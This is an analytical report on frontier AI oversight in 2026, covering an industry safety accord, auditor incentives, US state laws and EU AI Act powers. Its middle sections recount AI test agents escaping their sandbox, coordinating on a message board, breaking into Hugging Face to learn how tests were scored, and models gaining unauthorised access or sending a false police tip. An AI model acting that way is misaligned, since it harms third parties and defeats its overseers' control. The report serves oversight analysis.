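Supporters can point to the accord's speed. If the companies keep to the December dates, they will have external auditors about three months after the signing. Illinois, the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, passed its law in July 2026, but the first audits aren't due until 2028. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

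A shared promise among rivals also reduces the disadvantage of paying for careful audits, since a company that does so alone bears the cost and any delay while its competitors carry on. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it a start. Companies that have already built audit teams may object less when Congress makes such teams compulsory, and lawmakers would have some experience to draw on. David Sacks, by contrast, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests less interest in going further.

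Critics say the companies keep too much control. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose sanctions. The task force's planned warning system could partly meet this second objection by alerting officials to incidents, but an alert is different from an audit of the controls that should have prevented the incident.

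The most detailed criticism of the audits came from Desai (2026), an auditing executive, in the Fortune article *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*. She argued that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She asked for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of assessors' work.

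The article disclosed that Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Strict qualification rules would probably bring her firm business and keep out some competitors. Anyone can confirm the gaps she describes by reading the accord's short text, but her financial interest may matter more for her four remedies. All of them would leave the developer choosing and paying its assessor, which is how firms like hers usually earn their money.

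### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from a two-year experiment by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state pollution regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

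The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for a new system. They made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
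- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports had been accurate.

The other 240 plants stayed under the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but independent measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

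Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the change came from the incentives rather than the auditors' characters. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, a modest average change that came mostly from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for its own programme.

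A simple calculation shows why the parts of the reform work together. Suppose a false report keeps a client worth $100,000 in profit, while exposure would cost the auditor $400,000 in lost business. If 10% of reports get a repeat check that would expose a lie, the expected cost of lying is $40,000, so lying is still profitable. At 30%, the expected cost rises to $120,000 and lying loses money. Random assignment and central payment remove the $100,000 gain, because the auditor can no longer win repeat business by pleasing the client.

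The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Central payment alone might have done little if auditors had still expected nobody to check their work. A higher fee might have improved the audits by itself. The result supports only the full set of reforms, so anyone who copies just one can't tell from this experiment whether it will work.

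### What carries over to AI companies

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. The six signers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could draw each company's auditor from an approved list. The draw should be random to protect the companies as well as the public. If the task force picked auditors by hand, it could send a friendly firm to a favoured company and a hostile one to a company in dispute with the government. After the events of March and June, Anthropic would have reason to worry about this.

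The supply of auditors is a harder problem. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them already work for the companies or depend on them for access. With only a handful on the list, an auditor would return to the same company every few years and might again want to please it. Random assignment also spreads trade secrets among more outsiders, each of whom could leak them or later work for a competitor.

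Gujarat's greatest advantage was an agreed measurement. The law set a numerical limit for particulates, and a second engineer could sample the same chimney. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Two honest testers can get different results from the same model because one tried harder, used better tools or had more time, so a repeat check that disagrees with the first audit would not prove that the first auditor lied.

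Some safety controls are easier to measure than the dangers they guard against, and under the accord the outside auditor reports on controls. Suppose a company's auditor reports that the company's monitoring system catches 95% of a model's attempts to reach the internet. A second tester then stages 60 such attempts, and the system misses 8. A system that really caught 95% would miss eight or more only about 1% of the time, so the original report would need an explanation. Such checks could begin without agreement on how dangerous the model is. But they would miss faults that nobody thought to test for, which in AI may be the worst ones.

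The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine polluting plants or close them. The fall in pollution probably depended on this, since the largest reductions came from the plants most likely to be punished after an honest report. In a second experiment by the same economists, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), roughly doubling the rate of inspections at some Gujarat plants had little effect on average pollution. The extra inspections found more violations, but mostly minor ones that the regulator would not punish severely. Under the accord, even an honest audit goes to a board committee. It could still persuade a board that wanted to know the truth, but the Gujarat results give no reason to expect the same change in behaviour where nobody outside the company can act on the findings.

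Researchers could not repeat the experiment on the signatories. There are only 20 ways to choose three of the six companies for reform, so even a perfect result, with all three reformed companies doing better than the others, would happen by chance 5% of the time. Instead, if each company made 50 checkable claims about its controls, a second auditor could recheck a random sample of the 300 and measure how often the first auditor was wrong. This could begin in 2027 if the companies agreed.

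### How much an auditor can see

An independent auditor with poor access may still produce a worthless report. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it takes on trust. The table's last column illustrates how an auditor might check one claim, that a company monitors everything its AI agents do internally.

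| Level | Kind of audit | Checking the claim about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | limited in time, focused on particular systems, and reliant on much that the company supplies | read the policy and watch a demonstration |
| AAL-2 | covers more of the organisation, with deeper access to internal evidence | choose a sample of logs and question the engineers |
| AAL-3 | sustained verification that relies much less on the company's word | follow the logs over time and stage unannounced tests |
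| AAL-4 | continuous verification designed to withstand deception | confirm that nobody edited the logs or ran agents on computers outside the system |

The paper treats the first level as roughly the best of current practice, the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and the top two as still out of reach. It also proposes a wide scope that covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The accord's list of dangers mostly covers the first three.

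The accord doesn't specify an audit level, so one signatory could commission a short AAL-1 audit and another a demanding AAL-2 audit, and both could tell customers that an independent auditor had examined their controls. A requirement to publish the level, the scope and the auditor's other income from the company would fix much of this problem with little burden. It would not reveal any test material, so the arguments for keeping the cyber threshold secret don't apply.

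An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for access may soften a report to keep that access, even if a central fund pays the fee. Gujarat's auditors didn't face this problem because the law already gave them entry to the plants. An AI auditor would need a legal right of access, or at least a contract that commits the company to providing access for a fixed term, whatever the auditor finds.

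### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Annual audits may also be too slow. If a company replaces its main model every three months, an annual audit examines only one model in four near release. A model can cause harm even before release, while it writes code and runs experiments inside the company. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory and can watch a model's training and internal use as they happen.

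The proposal was part of his campaign in September and November 2026 to slow the most advanced AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed his September call. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposed a general pause.

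The wait would give the evaluators time to act. Without it, a company could use a new model for research on the day it finished training, and the model would already be shaping the next one while the evaluators studied it. The accord also lacks an outside decision-maker, which the power to block training would provide. The agreement Amodei signed in September therefore leaves out most of what he asked Congress for two months later. That is consistent with calling the accord a start, though doing both also let Anthropic present itself as a supporter of self-policing and regulation.

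Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff more easily than a new competitor can, and its chief executive would be helping to write the company's own rules. But a power to block training would most constrain the companies that train the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the plan would protect incumbents depends on its thresholds and on who would employ the evaluators.

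American banking shows that examiners based inside a company can still miss important activity. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, work full time inside the largest banks. In 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left the portfolio out of information it gave its examiners, and that the examiners had failed to pursue warning signs. Embedded AI evaluators could miss a research project in the same way unless they could inspect any system they chose without waiting for the company to tell them about it.

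Long postings create another difficulty, because evaluators who work alongside the staff may start to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. Regular rotation and a one- or two-year ban on joining the company afterwards would help. But evaluators would need time to understand a laboratory's systems, so rotating them every few months would lose much of the benefit of embedding them.

### Who may see, compel and punish under state law

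Three states have gone further than the accord by giving at least some duties legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The reports are mostly confidential.

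The California officials rely on the company's own reports. SB 53 does not require an independent audit or give the Office of Emergency Services a general right to search a company's records. It does protect employees who report serious dangers, and some can sue if the company retaliates. A worried engineer may be the state's best source of evidence that the company's report is wrong. These protections partly substitute for an audit right, but only if someone who knows about the problem is willing to risk their career to report it.

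New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The shorter deadline helps officials respond, but a company must first decide that an incident is critical. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that this may be harder than it looks. It notes that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

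In each state, the attorney general enforces the law. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of sales, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter more than the fine. Neither law lets officials halt a model because its safety reports are alarming.

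An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that refuses an audit will break the law, whereas a signatory of the accord that refuses one breaks a promise to the president. The requirement should also make it easier for auditors to get access, since a company that shuts its auditor out completely cannot comply.

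Compulsory audits can still be dishonest, as they were in Gujarat, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% were. If frontier developers pick and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, the state will be requiring by law the same arrangement that failed under Gujarat's old system. Illinois has more than a year before the first audits to consider random assignment of auditors and repeat checks.

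Congress could pass a law based on the accord that makes outside audits compulsory nationwide and lets states add stricter rules. It could instead write the accord's loose terms into a statute and override the state laws, as the Trump administration has long wanted to do with state regulation of AI. The accord allows either, because it refers to future law without saying what that law should contain.

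## OpenAI's escaped test agents and correction without outside powers

Two months before it signed the accord, OpenAI had a serious safety failure that no outsider had clear authority to stop. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Without an order from any court or official, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models, said so publicly, and later paused some of its most valuable work twice. But its staff had seen warning signs almost two months before they stopped the tests, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

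### From the first signs to disclosure

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards turned off. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
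| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
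| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their reports |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Three days later the two companies shared their findings and realized they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role publicly the next day, but it would probably have come out anyway.

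### The warnings in May and June

According to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI replied that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not known about the message board or understood its importance. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have.

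Poor internal reporting may explain what happened in May, when one team saw something odd and the people in charge of security apparently never heard about it. It does not explain why the test was still running on 27 June, since by then responders had found the message board, connected it to that test and advised that the test could continue. Stopping the test that day would have delayed some research, but the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

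Outsiders don't know why the staff gave that advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have felt pressure to keep the tests running, or they may have misread an unfamiliar kind of alert. Only the first would be a failure under stress, and the two need different remedies.

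### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate how the agents had behaved. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

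METR and Redwood also corrected an important point in OpenAI's account of the attack, even though the company had given them access voluntarily. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

But OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. That period starts on the day the cyber tests resumed, so it excludes both the May observation and the June advice. They were also studying the models' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped check OpenAI's technical findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which can keep such work confidential. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, oversaw the company's review. No independent investigator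 has published an account of why people at OpenAI let the tests continue.

Publicity may have helped bring about even this much outside scrutiny. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for fuller disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI announced the METR and Redwood investigation on 29 July, though it may already have been planning one.

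OpenAI's first public account also understated the extent of the problem. On 28 July it reported a "small number" of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties about various kinds of misbehaviour by its models, and its review was not finished, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI found these cases by searching its own records, and some affected organisations might never have learned of them otherwise.

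### The pauses and the halt system

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted fairly quickly. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models. Six days later they found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. Even a company with complete authority over a model may not know everywhere it is running.

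On 18 August OpenAI announced broader measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The break-in was one reason, and another was that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for models at the critical level even during development, so the company was partly following a rule it had written earlier. It was free to change that rule, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

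The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the permanent changes: training without live internet access, a central halt system, and required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

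| Correction | Who decided | Who verified it | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's own security tests | OpenAI resumes work case by case |
| September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's own investigation | OpenAI resumed work on 1 October |
| Training without live internet | OpenAI | OpenAI's strongest models, which try to break out | a new judgment by OpenAI that access is safe |
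| Central halt system | OpenAI | OpenAI reports the 35-second figure itself | OpenAI approves a restart |
| Reviews before staff use and release | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also prepares written safety arguments | OpenAI changes its own policy |

OpenAI could undo all of these measures without asking an outsider. Under its 2025 framework, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee oversees those decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a credible account of who can stop a system needs a named decision-maker, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI has given dates and a number, and has stopped its own work twice. But its August announcement doesn't name who decided to pause, and no independent observer watched the stops.

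The halt system can block a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order is likely to take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and must pause the work if they can't. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an hour could pass between the detection and the order.

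The 30-minute rule may matter more than the halt system because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if they had treated it as a most serious alert. By November OpenAI had automated the pause for the clearest cases. The system pauses a model's run when monitors detect it reaching the real internet, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). For frontier research, the model's output also stops if the halt system itself fails.

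OpenAI said in August that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident is a favourable test because the company had used what it learned from the break-in to improve the monitoring. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the designers had not seen. The monitors also rely partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) cited research showing that this does not always reveal what a model is doing.

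OpenAI accepted delays to its most advanced research as a result of these measures, and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, so OpenAI could not count on its rival to slow down as well.

### Which governments knew, and what they could order

The first known report to any authority came from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said on 16 July that it had told law enforcement about the intrusion, according to The Record, but it could not yet say whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure and its August post describe contacts with affected companies but do not mention notifying a government.

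California may have received a confidential report under SB 53, so the lack of a public one doesn't show that OpenAI failed to file. If the law's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents ran from 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. It is unclear whether the law covered this case. Its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death and injury, but it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes a catastrophe more likely.

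No US official had a power designed for stopping the tests, because the gap that Perez found in federal law extends to the states. The June executive order offered little help because its voluntary pathway applies before a model's release, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. The Commerce Department could perhaps have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. That might have kept foreign employees away from the model, but it would not have required the company to stop testing. European officials might also have lacked authority over it, since Europe's rules may not cover an internal model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

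State officials did have the power to demand evidence. In late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Officials could eventually use a subpoena to learn why staff let the June test continue, but a subpoena could not have prevented the break-in because no official knew that anything was wrong.

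Even with a stronger stop power, officials could have solved that problem only if OpenAI had been required to report escapes from its test environment, or if an evaluator inside the company had been able to see its security alerts. The evaluator might have missed the significance of the message board, as OpenAI's own staff did, but as an outsider would have had less reason to keep the tests running and could have taken the alert to someone else. OpenAI had already called for mandatory testing and independent audits in June. Since the incident, it has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

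### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure also led a competitor to look for similar failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

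No one outside Anthropic could have ordered this search, which uncovered failures that a routine audit would probably have missed. If each of the four incidents appeared in only one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. A company can search all of its records at once, which gives it an advantage over an outside inspector. But Anthropic began looking only after a rival's failure became public, and it did not find all four incidents at first.

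Anthropic took longer to find a less serious case. In July its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so the recipient had no reason to complain. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On 9 October Anthropic published this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

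Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days, and OpenAI identified the source four days after Hugging Face went public. In Philadelphia, where no victim noticed the error, it went undetected for far longer. The comparison is rough, since a break-in leaves more traces than a single false tip, but it suggests that self-correction is slower when the people affected don't notice the harm.

### Voluntary correction or outside pressure

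Critics sometimes understate the case for trusting the companies. OpenAI published findings that embarrassed it, gave outsiders access to its models' reasoning, and stopped profitable work although no law required it to. Anthropic looked for its own failures and disclosed them. Both companies changed how they run tests, possibly sooner than a fine or lawsuit would have made them.

The July break-in is still poor evidence that companies correct serious errors in time. OpenAI stopped the tests six days after the agents had finished compromising Hugging Face. It disclosed the incident after Hugging Face did, and it had reason to think the truth would come out. Hugging Face and the press therefore substituted for the missing outside powers, and the correction still came late. Under the test set out at the start, the case does not count against the need for audit rights or stop powers.

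The September pause is much better evidence for self-correction. OpenAI's own monitoring caught the escape, no victim is known to have raised the alarm, and the company gave up 11 days of work on its most capable models. But the escape seems to have been far less serious than the July break-in, and OpenAI was already under investigation in Alabama. It had also built much of the monitoring because of what happened to Hugging Face. The pause shows that a company can respond well soon after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would respond years after its last scandal, with a rival about to release a better model.

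The day after the 20 September escape, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the July incident, warning that stopping one such incident does not assure that people can keep control of more capable systems. The September case is also one that OpenAI chose to publish. A fairer measure of OpenAI's reliability would use records of all its serious alerts, including unannounced ones, showing how long each took to reach someone who could stop the work and what that person decided. OpenAI presumably has most of those records, but no outsider has a general right to inspect them.

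## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

Twelve days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, the European Commission gained powers that no US law on AI gives to an official. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and require a company to take a model off the European market. The powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that binds any company supplying these models in the European Union (EU), wherever it is based. By early December 2026, the Commission was known to have used only the mildest power, which is to ask for information.

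### A code written with the companies

The Act states its duties for these models briefly and in general terms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

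A code of practice details how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants and separate workshops for the companies it was aimed at. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. Signers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance some other way.

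OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the first list of signatories to the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The companies therefore helped to write the standard that officials will judge them by, which gave them a chance to weaken it. But a company that abandons the European code still has to obey the Act, whereas a company that leaves the White House Accord has no remaining obligations under it. Signing the code may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must consider commitments made under the code when setting the amount.

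### From questions to a recall

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, usually starts with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider must hand over its required documentation and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. This could include internal records of safety decisions, such as a record of why OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June, if the Act covers that test.

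If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and it must consider their commercial ties with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Unlike the accord's auditors, these experts work for the regulator. This is the strongest audit right over frontier models among the arrangements examined so far.

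A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a danger. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 people, to approve an alert. Under *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers, but it doesn't have to, and it has no deadline for replying, so the panel can't force a decision.

*Article 93* contains the stop power. The Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. If the provider offers commitments during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

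The July regulation adds a faster route for urgent cases. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these orders, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires similar emergency orders to run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. A company might argue that the Commission could not use a procedural regulation to give itself the power to order interim measures, since the AI Act's articles on model enforcement don't mention them.

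The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is far more than the fines of about $1 million in the US state laws, but a company could still decide that withdrawing its best model would cost it more.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office separate powers over AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. Some of these powers are stronger than those over the models themselves.

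| | Models | Companies' own AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Entering business premises | no power in the Act | yes, within the EU |
| Daily penalties for continued refusal | the Act mentions them but sets no rate | up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Reply to an outside authority's warning | no deadline for answering the scientific panel | within four months for a national regulator, with reasons for any refusal to act |
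| Publishing decisions | no general duty | required for fines, findings of non-compliance and binding commitments |

The difference could matter in a dispute over a model that a company uses only internally, because the AI Office would have no product through which to exercise its powers over the model.

### Hearings and the Court of Justice

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider then receives the documents cited in the findings, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence unredacted, but they can't share it with the provider. This has the same weakness as classified review, since the engineers who know the model best can't check the evidence. The Commission can also withhold its internal documents and its correspondence with the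 scientific panel.

A company facing a recall has different rights, which the Act takes from EU product-safety law, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards, followed by a prompt review. Anthropic had no such right when Commerce sent its June letter about Fable and Mythos.

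The Commission itself holds the hearing, so an independent appeal has to go to the EU courts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the rule that the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge normally starts in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

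That last rule is important because full cases are slow. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and Intel's victory became final only in 2024. A model would be obsolete after 15 years, so an appeal against a wrongful recall is useful only if the company can win a suspension within weeks.

### The first four months of enforcement

Providers have had to follow the rules since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. July's amendments postponed many of the Act's other rules, including those for high-risk systems, but not these powers. Providers have until August 2027, however, to make models released before August 2025 comply.

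The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It titled them "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request". The rules for models contain no such option, so a provider that relied on the title and declined could be fined.

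*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some questions concerned safety and others copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues or had not published training summaries. This suggests that companies that stay out of the voluntary process can expect closer attention.

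The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer security incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies' replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether compelling them to respond produced anything they had not already volunteered.

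On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No evaluation, recall or fine under the model rules had become public by early December.

### Research models and military uses

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before a model's release. OpenAI's escaped research model may fall under that exemption. But the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to address dangers that arise during development. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The Commission has a stronger case when a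 model was already on sale than when it was unreleased. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the AI Office's audit right would begin only after the stage at which both companies' worst known failures occurred.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. A general-purpose model that a company sells to the public remains covered even if soldiers also use it, but the AI Office cannot regulate what the soldiers do with it. If a European defence ministry insisted on "all lawful uses" of a model, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, the dispute would therefore fall largely outside the Act, and the company would have to rely on its contract and national law.

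### Thirty-six people and a trade dispute

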